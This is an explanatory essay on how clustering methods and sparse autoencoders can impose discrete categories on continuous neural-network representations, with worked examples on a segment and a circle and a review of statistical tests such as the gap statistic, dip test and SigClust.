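# Discrete features and continuous structure: when clustering and sparse autoencoders mislead about neural network representations

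## Background: activations, clusters, sparse autoencoders and manifolds

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their research produces an inventory of the model's concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic text and Tuesday. Clustering methods do this by sorting data points into groups. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained on the activity of a larger one, do it by breaking each data point into a few entries from a learned list. Both return separate items even when the model is representing something that varies smoothly, such as colour or temperature. It is easy to assume that the model also represents these items separately. Whether that is right depends on the method, the data and how someone wants to use the inventory.

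### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one position in the input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes an activation for every token. If the list has d entries, the activation is a point in a d-dimensional space. Studying what a model represents therefore largely means studying where these points lie.

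The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis: each concept has a direction in the space, and the strength of the concept is how far the activation extends along that direction. The idea goes back to word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words. There the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen", as if gender were a fixed step that one could take from any starting word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the modern statement, in which an activation is a sum of directions a₁, a₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength:

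z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds two conditions. The strengths are never negative, and for any one input at most K of the M strengths differ from zero. So a model may have a huge number of concepts, but any one input involves only a few of them. The strengths can be complicated functions of the input, since only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear.

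It is hard to say how much of this is true. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). They list circular representations of weekdays among the counterexamples to the strong version and object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute. Whether a feature looks linear also depends on which concept one looks for. In one experiment they describe, researchers took a network trained on records of Othello games and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off an activation as a weighted sum. Probes for "my disc or your disc" were right 99 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 75 percent for "black disc or white disc".

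Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector. Olah thinks the second claim matters much more. Unlike the first, it can still hold if some concepts turn out to need a curve.

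### Superposition

A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, yet language models appear to represent far more than d concepts. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents concepts along directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network represented more than two features, using directions that were not all at right angles.

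Features stored this way can interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Sparse features rarely interfere because they are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can filter out some of the noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

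Interpretability researchers need special tools because of superposition. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, a single neuron will tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot identify the concepts by examining neurons one at a time.

### From directions to manifolds

Going from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple leads back to red, so the natural shape for hue is a closed loop rather than a direction with a strength. In the loose sense common in this literature, a manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface, possibly bent, that the activations for one concept lie on or near.

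A manifold has two kinds of dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. A circle of hues has intrinsic dimension 1, because a single angle identifies each hue. A manifold's embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. For the circle this is 2, because a circle doesn't fit in a straight line. Bending the circle out of its plane raises the embedding dimension but leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1.

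Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, build this into a general model, the additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts i that are active

Here x is the activation, mᵢ is a point on the manifold for concept i, and fᵢ is the map that places this point in activation space. On this model, the activation for a phrase like "a cold blue morning" might be the sum of a point on a temperature curve, a point on a colour surface and a point on a curve for the time of day. If a manifold is a ray, a straight line going out from zero, then fᵢ(mᵢ) is a strength times a direction. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. For a circle of hues, the term would be r·cos θ·v₁ + r·sin θ·v₂ plus a constant, where θ is the hue, r is the radius, and v₁ and v₂ are two perpendicular directions.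 The model also allows superposition, which occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than d.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, consider a circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace, though no single line can represent it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, likewise treat the hypothesis as a family of claims, most of which do not require a feature to be one-dimensional. Olah's description is more useful for judging discrete methods. Each point on the manifold defines its own ray, so the manifold could be called an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. A method with a finite list of features has to pick some of these rays, and the manifold gives no reason to prefer any of them.

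The additive model is an idealisation, and Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks follow it. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". The sum fails in at least one case. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how language models represent two parameters of a distribution, μ and σ, and tried to predict the activation for each pair by combining a curve for μ with a curve for σ. The predictions missed the true averages, possibly because the two parameters interact.

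### K-means

K-means is the standard example of a clustering method. The user supplies the data and a number k. The method then looks for k groups S₁ to Sₖ that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ Σ ‖x − cⱼ‖², where the inner sum runs over the points x in group Sⱼ

The vector cⱼ is the centroid, the mean of the points in the group. The sum therefore measures how poorly the centroids approximate the data.

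The usual k-means procedure is Lloyd's algorithm, described in *On the Efficiency of K-Means Clustering* (2020). It takes k data points as starting centroids, assigns every point to its nearest centroid, and then moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a different start would have led to a better one. *Breathing K-Means* (2020) notes that the quality of the result can vary enormously with the starting points.

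K-means puts every point in exactly one of k groups, with k chosen in advance. Its formula has no term for empty space between groups. The statistician Christian Hennig notes in *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) that k-means penalizes large distances within a cluster but gives little weight to gaps between clusters.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of strengths, most of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. In the simplest form, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out in a short primer, the encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The decoder computes

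x̂ = Dz + b

where each column of D is a decoder direction and b is a constant. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is a latent. (Papers usually say "feature", which invites confusion with whatever the model itself represents.) There can be many more latents than there are dimensions in x.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active latents, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Bhalla and colleagues' definition fixes every decoder direction at length one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z for each input.

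Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means assuming the linear representation hypothesis, that activations are sparse sums of directions, and searching for those directions. K-means has the same form, but exactly one entry of z is non-zero and that entry must equal 1, so the columns of D are the centroids. An SAE is more flexible because several latents can be active at once, each with a graded strength. It can cover a circle with one small fixed group of latents (capture) or with different latents for different stretches (tiling), but in both cases the list of latents is finite.

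The encoder's design also limits which features a sparse autoencoder can find. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK latent is active in a wedge-shaped region, which suits concepts that occupy their own range of angles. TopK also allows the same number of latents, K, for every input, and in the paper's tests on synthetic data it reconstructed concepts poorly when their dimension exceeded K.

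The last step is to name the latents. Someone, now usually another language model, reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "citations in scientific papers". This description makes the latent look like a category with a settled meaning, whatever the shape of the underlying data.

### Four things a discrete description can get wrong

Suppose a method reports eight colour clusters in a model's activations. This is most clearly misleading if the activations don't form groups at all. They might be spread evenly around a loop, with no thinly populated regions between the reported clusters.

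Alternatively, there may be groups, but not eight of them. The user chooses k in k-means and the number of latents in an SAE, so the number of clusters or features in the output is at least partly the user's choice.

The boundaries may also be in the wrong places, even when the groups are real and their number is right. K-means always puts the boundary halfway between neighbouring centroids, and Hennig notes that it tends to produce clusters of roughly equal size. A broad group can therefore lose its outer members to a compact neighbour. If the data form a continuum, there is no correct place for a boundary.

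People tend to overlook the last error, which is to treat the pieces as independent. Engels and colleagues define precisely when a multi-dimensional feature can be split, or is "reducible": some rotation and shift must divide it into two parts, a and b. These parts must either be statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never be active together. Their example of the first condition is latitude and longitude, and their example of the second is dog breeds. In either case, listing the parts separately loses little information. A circle meets neither condition, because however one rotates the axes, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to at most two values, and both coordinates are nearly always non-zero.

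A clustering can make one of these errors without the others, as the days of the week show. English has seven names for days, so activations taken at those names may well form seven real clusters, and k-means with k = 7 could find them and put the boundaries in harmless places. The clustering would then have no error in existence, number or boundaries, but it would still leave out that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. A model needs that order to work out "three days after Friday".

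The days of the week also show how a continuous description can imply too much. A smooth circle drawn through the seven clusters makes every point between them seem meaningful. Olah suggests checking whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence that the stretch in between is real. Neither the discrete nor the continuous description should be the default. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) examined how language models represent time expressions and found circles and lines for some features and clusters for others.

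### Summaries and claims about kinds

How much each of these errors matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), Hennig distinguishes "constructive" aims of clustering from "realist" ones. A researcher with a constructive aim splits the data because the split is useful, whether or not the groups differ in any essential way, as is often the case with market segments. A realist aim is to find distinctions that existed before the analysis, as a biologist does with species. Statisticians call simply subdividing objects "dissection", a term that *Partitions*, a text on classification methods, credits to Kendall in 1966.

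A partition can summarize data well even when the data contain no groups. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle, k-means can divide them into eight equal arcs whose centroids account for about 95 percent of the variance. The borders between the arcs are arbitrary, because rotating them all by any angle would give an equally good fit. Such a summary may be enough for storage or a quick overview, but the 95 percent is not evidence that the data contain eight kinds of thing.

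Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry somewhere in its latents. That makes the SAE a good summary of the activations, but it doesn't show that the latents are the units in which the model works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem yet establishes that recovered features are a model's unique and complete ontology.

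A task doesn't always make it obvious which of the two uses applies. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and their two main examples illustrate different uses. The first is a search for concepts that predict which news headlines get clicks. A latent that covers an arbitrary stretch of a continuum can do that job, as long as it also predicts clicks on new headlines. The second is an account of which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers. This is a claim about the model, so a latent for "numbers between 10 and 20" would mislead if the model has a smooth number line and the SAE divided it into intervals.

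Realist claims about clusters may be defensible, but Hennig warns that data alone cannot settle them. A researcher must first say what would count as a real group, such as one separated by a gap or one that reappears when the analysis is repeated on new data, and then choose a method suited to finding it. Meaningful categories may also fail to appear as clusters. Hennig's example is that male and female are meaningful categories of human beings, yet men's and women's answers to an attitude survey may not differ noticeably, let alone form two clusters.

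## What clustering does to data that contain no groups

Running a clustering method on data that contain no groups can show how much of the result comes from the method and how much from the data. A line segment and a circle are enough for this test. The segment is the simplest model of a quantity like temperature, and the circle is the simplest model of hue or the time of day. Suppose points cover each shape evenly. The figures for these two shapes are calculated directly from the definitions, not taken from a published experiment, and assume very large samples unless a sample size is given.

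### A line segment cut in two

If points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with k = 2 cuts the interval into two pieces. Each centroid is in the middle of its piece, and the cut is halfway between the centroids, so the pieces must be equally long. This puts the cut at 0.5 and the centroids at 0.25 and 0.75.

A common way to judge the result is explained variance, the share of the total squared distance from the mean that disappears when one measures each point from its own centroid instead. Points spread evenly over a length L have variance L²/12. The whole segment, of length 1, therefore has variance 1/12, and each half has variance 1/48. This is a quarter as much, so two clusters explain 75 percent of the variance. With k clusters, each piece has length 1/k and the explained share is 1 − 1/k².

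Another common measure is the silhouette score, which compares two averages for each point. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a value near 0 means it lies near a border. For a point x in the left half of the segment, a = 2x² − x + 1/4 and b = 3/4 − x, so the silhouette is (2 − 8x²)/(3 − 4x). This is 0.67 at the left end of the segment, rises to about 0.76 and then drops to 0 at the cut. The mean over all points is 2 − (5/4)·ln 3, or about 0.63.

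The segment scores well above 0.5, which *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2022) calls the traditional threshold for concluding that data are clustered.

### A circle cut in seven

Now spread the points evenly around a circle of radius 1. K-means divides it into k equal arcs. The centroid of an arc lies slightly inside the circle, at a distance from the centre of

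r = sin(π/k) / (π/k)

The total variance is 1, so the clusters explain a share r² of it and leave about π²/(3k²) unexplained. For k = 7, r is about 0.967 and the explained share is 93.5 percent. Six arcs explain 91.2 percent and eight explain 95.0 percent, so the high share for seven is not evidence of seven categories, even if a researcher expected that number.

The ends of the segment determine where its cuts must go. A circle has no ends, so its cuts can rotate freely. A point that shares a cluster with its left-hand neighbour in one solution may share one with its right-hand neighbour in another, and k-means provides no basis for choosing between them. A sparse autoencoder that tiles a circle has a similar freedom.

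### Explained variance, the elbow and the silhouette

| k | Segment: variance explained | Segment: mean silhouette | Circle: variance explained | Circle: mean silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 0.63 | 40.5% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 0.59 | 68.4% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 96.0% | 0.56 | 87.5% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 98.0% | 0.55 | 93.5% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.54 | 96.8% | 0.51 |

High explained variance means that the points lie close to their centroids, which happens on any bounded shape with enough centroids, whether or not the data contain groups. If a data set contains two groups separated by a gap twice as wide as either group, k-means explains 96 percent of the variance with k = 2, and it explains the same share for the unbroken segment with k = 5.

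Explained variance always rises with k, so many people look for the point where it stops rising quickly. *An Overview on Clustering Methods* (2012) describes this "elbow criterion", in which the analyst plots explained variance against the number of clusters and chooses the k where the curve bends. On the segment, the second cluster adds 75 percentage points, the third adds 14 and the fourth adds 5, which looks like a clear elbow at k = 2. But the unexplained share is 1/k², which falls to a quarter of its previous value whenever k doubles, whether from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. So no value of k is special, and the apparent elbow comes from where the plot begins. The circle's curve bends more gently, and a reader could argue for an elbow at 4 or 5.

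Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that the criterion severely lacks theoretical support and that reviewers should reject conclusions drawn from it. He adds that getting k clusters back falsely suggests success, and that searching for the best k makes no sense if k-means is the wrong tool for the problem.

The silhouette score does no better. On the segment it is highest at k = 2 and stays above 0.5 however large k becomes. On the circle it rises slowly with k towards about 0.52. A researcher who maximised it would therefore choose two clusters for the segment and as many as possible for the circle. The score can never favour a single cluster, because b requires a second one.

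*Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) ran k-means on a simulated Gaussian cloud, which has one peak and no subgroups. The silhouette criterion still selected seven clusters, and a plot of their average profiles made them look like meaningful subgroups.

The score can also miss real groups. Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated data sets with two subgroups, and without prior dimensionality reduction, none reached 0.5. *Understanding the Theoretical Guarantees of DPM* (2025) gives an example with three Gaussian groups. The score was 0.72 when two of the groups shared a cluster, and it fell when the algorithm correctly separated them.

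### Stability across samples

A more demanding check is whether the clustering comes back on new data. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. For each number of clusters k, the analyst makes several altered versions of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples, clusters each one, and measures how much the clusterings disagree. One measure is the fraction of points whose labels differ after the labels are matched as well as possible. The analyst then chooses the k with the least disagreement. The intuition is that the algorithm has to split a real group when k is too large and merge groups when k is too small, and that which groups it splits or merges varies by chance.

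The segment and the circle are both counterexamples to this intuition. The segment has one best division for every k, so its clusters are always stable. With 10,000 points, the cut for k = 2 typically falls about 0.3 percent of the segment's length from the midpoint. The cut is highly reproducible even though the data have no gap there.

On the circle, two independent samples give cuts at unrelated angles, and the two clusterings disagree on a quarter of the points on average, even after the best matching of labels. Here the instability shows that the cuts are arbitrary. But the segment contains no groups either, so the difference in stability comes from symmetry.

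Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved the general result in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), using the evenly covered segment as their first example. As a sample grows, the k-means sum for any partition approaches its value for the underlying distribution. Whether or not the data contain gaps, the clustering is therefore stable if one partition is uniquely best, since large samples all lead to it. If several partitions tie because of a symmetry in the data, random differences between samples decide which one k-means chooses, and the clustering is unstable.

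In another of their examples, a small change in the data reverses the result of the check. Points lie evenly on two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, forming two clear groups. With k = 3, k-means must split one of them. Splitting either is equally good, so the result is unstable, as expected when k is wrong. But if a tiny share of the points is moved from the left interval to the right, splitting the right interval becomes the unique best solution, and k = 3 becomes stable even though there are still two groups.

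Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007), in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, strengthened the result for distributions with finitely many possible values, where stability depends only on the number of optimal solutions. Rakhlin and Caponnetto, in a paper of the same title, studied what happens when only part of the data changes. When several solutions tie, the shift from stable to unstable comes when around √n points change, where n is the sample size. If far fewer points change, the solutions stay close, even when infinitely many tie, as on the circle. A check that replaced only 20 of 10,000 points could therefore make the seven arcs look reproducible.

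### Replies in defence of stability

These results seemed to conflict with practitioners' experience that stability was useful. Shamir and Tishby tried to explain the discrepancy in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples* and developed their answer further in *Stability and Model Selection in K-Means Clustering* (2010). They argued for looking at how quickly disagreement fades as the sample grows. Multiplied by √n, the disagreement settles at a level that depends on k and on how many points lie near the boundaries, because a small shift in a boundary relabels many points in a crowded region but none in an empty one.

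So stability carries some information about gaps. Von Luxburg concludes that high instability tends to mean that cluster boundaries run through dense regions, at least when the best solution is unique. She thinks that boundaries through dense regions usually come with high instability in practice too, but Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) constructed stable clusterings that have such boundaries.

Another defence is that the 2006 theorem assumes k-means always finds the best solution, whereas the real algorithm uses random starts and does not always find it. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg, 2009) shows how this can help in choosing k. Suppose the data consist of two well-separated Gaussian groups on a line, and the starting rule puts at least one centroid in each. With k = 2 the algorithm is stable. With k = 3 one group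 has to take two centroids. About half the runs split the first group and half split the second, and this instability correctly indicates that three clusters are too many.

This defence assumes separated groups, so it does not help with the segment. The algorithm can stop only when every cut lies halfway between neighbouring centroids. On an evenly covered segment, all the pieces must then have equal length. For any given k, every random start therefore ends at the same division.

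Von Luxburg is cautiously optimistic about the check for data with a few well-separated, compact groups, on the order of 10 rather than 100. Used alone on the segment, though, it would usually select a small k, because disagreement tends to grow with k even in data without clusters. She describes corrections that compare the disagreement with its value on artificial data without groups, which amounts to testing a null hypothesis.

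### Hierarchical, density-based and mixture methods

Some clustering methods don't require k in advance, and it is natural to hope that they would leave the segment and the circle whole.

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, producing a tree. Cutting the tree at some height gives the groups. The result depends greatly on how "closest" is defined. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the k-means sum. If its tree for the segment joins equal halves at each level, the last merge adds 75 percent of the total variance and the merges just below it add about 9 percent each. *An Overview on Clustering Methods* mentions judging a number of clusters by its "lifetime", the range of heights at which a cut yields that number. This rule strongly favours two clusters for the segment. In the simulations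 by Dalmaijer and colleagues, hierarchical clustering gave results very similar to those of k-means.

Single linkage, by contrast, defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their nearest members. On a well-sampled segment or circle, all the merges happen at very small heights, so the tree has no long branches to suggest distinct groups. An analyst can take this as a sign that the data form one continuous body. If the analyst asks for two groups anyway, single linkage cuts the segment at its largest gap, which arises by chance and could be almost anywhere.

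Density-based methods, such as DBSCAN and its descendant HDBSCAN, treat clusters as crowded regions separated by emptier ones. A simplified version joins points that are within a small distance of each other. Suppose 1,000 points fall at random on a segment of length 1. If the method joins neighbours less than 0.01 apart, the chance of any break is about 4 percent, so it will nearly always return a single cluster. Points on a circle of the same length give almost the same result. These methods can therefore correctly return a single cluster when the data contain no groups, but only at a suitable scale. Halving the joining distance to 0.005 produces six or seven breaks on average, all due to chance in the sampling.

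HDBSCAN forms clusters only from crowded regions, so it may leave many points without a cluster. Dalmaijer and colleagues found that it recovered their simulated groups well only after UMAP had compressed the data into a few dimensions.

No amount of data can prove that there are no groups, even though data can show that a distribution has at least two density peaks. Hennig cites a 1988 result by Donoho that, however large the sample, any distribution has alternatives with arbitrarily many more peaks that the sample could not distinguish from it. A sample therefore can't rule out a second peak.

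Gaussian mixture models treat the data as draws from several bell-shaped distributions and estimate the position, spread and weight of each. The analyst can fit models with one, two or more components and compare them with a criterion such as BIC, which penalises extra parameters. The comparison can select one component, which is correct for a single Gaussian cloud. But a flat segment isn't bell-shaped, and two overlapping Gaussians fit it better than one. By a rough calculation, two components will usually have a better BIC than one once there are about 100 points, and larger samples will justify still more components. A single Gaussian fits the circle even worse, because its peak falls in the empty middle.

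Hennig makes the general point that if the true distribution differs even slightly from a mixture with k components, a mixture with more components can approximate it as closely as one likes. The extra components then correct the shape of the fitted curve, and it would be a mistake to treat them as distinct groups in the data.

### What soft assignment repairs

A mixture model also gives each point a probability of belonging to each component. Fuzzy c-means, a relative of k-means, similarly divides each point's membership among clusters. On the segment, the point at 0.5 would belong equally to both halves. The sharp border there would disappear, because the points at 0.499 and 0.501 would have nearly the same memberships instead of different labels.

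Dalmaijer and colleagues note that hard labels imply too much certainty about points roughly halfway between two centroids. They also found that soft methods could detect overlapping Gaussian groups with centres somewhat closer together than k-means required.

Harrell (2024), in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, recommends keeping more than the label when sorting patients into disease subtypes. One can record each patient's distance to every cluster centroid and use those distances to predict outcomes. On the segment, a label captures 75 percent of the variance in position, while the distances to the two centroids determine the position exactly. On the circle, the distances to any three of the seven centroids are enough. The centroids then serve as reference points in a coordinate system, so their arbitrary positions matter little.

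Reading the reference points as categories is misleading. Soft memberships fix the boundaries, but the existence and number of the groups remain as doubtful as before, because someone still has to choose k and all the centroids on the circle can still be rotated together.

Harrell also proposes a check on whether hard labels are adequate. More than four fifths of the points must be closer to their own cluster centre than a fifth of the median distance between pairs of centres. The segment fails with k = 2, where only 40 percent of its points are that close, but passes with k = 10, where all of them are. The check measures whether clusters are compact enough for a label to replace a position, and any continuum will pass if it is divided into enough clusters.

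### Clusters relative to a purpose

All this assumes that "no groups" is the right answer for the segment and the circle, but Hennig would reply that the right answer depends on what the clusters are for. If the aim is to represent every point by one of two centroids with the least squared error, the two halves of the segment are the true clusters. He argues that most clustering methods define in this way what counts as a true cluster.

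He lists 13 properties that people may want from clusters, such as small distances within a cluster, gaps between clusters, good representation by centroids, stability and roughly equal sizes. Some of these conflict. Representing points well by centroids may require clusters with no gap between them, and a connected dense region may contain points that are very far apart. In one of his examples, a distribution built from five Gaussian components has four density peaks and, at a suitable threshold, three separate dense regions. K-means with k = 5 divides it in another way, and the correct answer depends on the application.

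Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023), in *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, start from the premise that no data set has a unique best clustering. They add that a user may believe at first that clusters are needed and later find that they aren't.

This reply answers the complaint that k-means made a mistake. A designer who wants seven swatches to stand for all hues can use the seven arcs, and it doesn't matter that the arcs could have started elsewhere. K-means can represent elongated groups only by breaking them into pieces, and von Luxburg similarly writes that it does not really matter whether there are five pieces or seven.

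But the reply doesn't make every claim about clusters equally good. If a cluster is defined as a dense region with a sparser region around it, whether the segment contains two clusters is a question of fact, and it doesn't. Hennig's category of realist aims allows for such questions. If someone uses the seven arcs to claim that a neural network treats hues within an arc alike and hues in neighbouring arcs differently, the position of every cut matters, and on a circle those positions are arbitrary.

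## Telling groups from gradients: tests and cases from other sciences

A statistical test for clusters compares the data with a null hypothesis, which describes data without groups. The analyst computes a statistic on the real data and on many data sets simulated from the null, then checks how often the simulated values are at least as extreme as the real one. If they rarely are, the analyst rejects the null.

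Rejecting the null hypothesis may mean that the data contain groups, or only that they differ from the null in some other way. Failing to reject it doesn't show that there are no groups, because the sample may be too small or the groups may overlap. The test cases are again the evenly covered segment and circle, with figures calculated as before.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, compared the spread within clusters with the spread that the same algorithm leaves in data without groups. The procedure has four steps:

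1. Cluster the data for each k from 1 upwards and record Wₖ, which for k-means is the sum of squared distances to the centroids.
2. Draw B reference data sets of the same size, spread evenly over a box that encloses the data, and cluster them in the same way.
3. Compute Gap(k), the average of log Wₖ over the reference sets minus log Wₖ for the real data.
4. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s, where s is the standard deviation of the reference values at k+1, slightly enlarged to allow for the limited number of simulations.

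Unlike the silhouette, the gap statistic can indicate a single cluster. It usually does so on the segment, because the reference data have the same distribution as the real data and the gap stays near zero. But the margin is only one standard deviation, so by a rough calculation the rule still gives more than one cluster in about a fifth of samples from the segment.

The circle causes more trouble because the box around it is a filled square. On a curve, the k-means error falls roughly as 1/k², but over a filled area it falls only as 1/k. With one cluster, the square has a third less error than a circle that just fits inside it, but with ten clusters it has about twice as much. The gap therefore grows with k, and an analyst who picks the k with the largest gap will choose the largest k tested. The test correctly shows that the points don't fill the square, but that isn't evidence that they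 form groups.

R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes a second kind of box, aligned with the directions in which the data vary most. This helps with a tilted segment but not with a circle, which has no such direction. According to the same page, the rule gives k = 1 whenever all the standard deviations exceed the differences between successive gaps, so a result of one cluster may only mean that the estimates are noisy.

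The gap statistic can also miss obvious groups. In *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011) simulated 1,530 points in two Gaussian groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart. The statistic found both groups when one was up to four times as large as the other, but only one cluster when the ratio was eight to one. The paper also cites earlier reports that the statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters.

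*The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) applies the same idea to the elbow criterion. The method measures how sharply the error curve bends at each k and compares the bend with those in reference data without groups. For evenly spread data in D dimensions, the expected bend is about (1 + 2/D)/k when k is large. The segment's elbow at k = 2 would therefore not be evidence of groups, because the reference data have the same elbow. The method gives a p-value for every k, so it can detect structure at several scales. But it uses the same two kinds of box as the gap statistic, so it can also report groups where the data only follow a curve.

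### The dip test

The dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) uses the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the share of points below each value. If there is only one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve of this shape. The dip can't exceed 0.25, the value for data with half the points at 0 and half at 1.

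The null hypothesis is that the distribution has a single peak. Many shapes fit this description, so Hartigan and Hartigan chose one to simulate from, the uniform distribution. In large samples, it produces larger dips than any other single-peaked distribution. Points spread evenly along the segment match this reference case, so the test should wrongly reject the single-peak hypothesis in only about 5 percent of samples at the usual threshold. As the sample grows, the segment's dip shrinks towards zero, while the dip for two equal groups separated by a gap twice as wide as either stays at about 0.17.

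Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) point out in *Z-Dip* that with a large sample, the dip test can detect a second peak too small to matter. They also claim that with enough data the test rejects even distributions that are truly single-peaked. That is hard to reconcile with the test's use of the uniform distribution as its null, which should keep such errors rare. To make samples of different sizes easier to compare, they subtract the mean dip expected under the null from the observed dip and divide by the standard deviation under the null. For very large samples, they also recommend testing a smaller subsample.

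Failing to reject a single peak is weak evidence against groups. Two equally large Gaussian groups with the same spread form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Even when there are two peaks, the dip test may lack the power to detect them. *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010) applied the dip test to star clusters in our galaxy and got a 90 percent probability of two peaks, while a Gaussian mixture test on the same data gave at least 99.9 percent. The mixture test gains power by assuming Gaussian groups, so a single group that isn't Gaussian can mislead it.

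The dip test works on one list of numbers, so data with many dimensions must first be reduced to one. The choice of reduction can reverse the result. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) finds a promising direction in one half of the data, projects the other half onto it and tests whether the projection has a single peak. If the data form a circle, the test will reject a single peak in a large enough sample, because the projection of a circle onto any line is crowded at both ends and sparse in the middle. An analyst could easily mistake the two ends for two groups.

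*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) instead applies the dip test to the distances between all pairs of points. If the points form separate groups, these distances can have two peaks, one from short distances within groups and one from long distances between them. On a circle, distances become steadily more common up to the full diameter, while on a segment they become steadily less common as they get longer. Both distributions have only one peak, so this version of the test would treat neither shape as clustered.

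### SigClust

*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes SigClust, a test for data with many variables and few observations, such as gene measurements from a small number of tumours. The null hypothesis is that all the data come from one multivariate Gaussian distribution. The test statistic is the cluster index, the share of the variance that remains within clusters after k-means divides the data into two, so a small index means the clusters are tight.

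The analyst computes the index for the real data and then estimates the variance along each of the data's main directions. The analyst next simulates many Gaussian data sets with the same variances and computes the index for each. The p-value is the share of simulated indices that are at least as small as the real one.

For a single Gaussian cloud, Huang and colleagues show that the index is

1 − (2/π) · λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

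where λ₁ is the variance along the widest direction and the sum in the denominator runs over all directions. In one dimension this comes to 0.36. The segment has an index of 0.25, so k-means divides it more tightly than it would a Gaussian. With about 100 points, SigClust would usually reject the null, even though the segment has no gap. It would also reject the circle in a large sample, because the circle's index is 0.59 and the matching Gaussian's is 0.68.

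Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform data may not count as a single cluster in SigClust's sense. The alternative hypothesis is only that the data are not Gaussian, so a rejection can't distinguish two groups from a bent or flat-topped continuum. Someone asking whether a concept is discrete needs to make that distinction.

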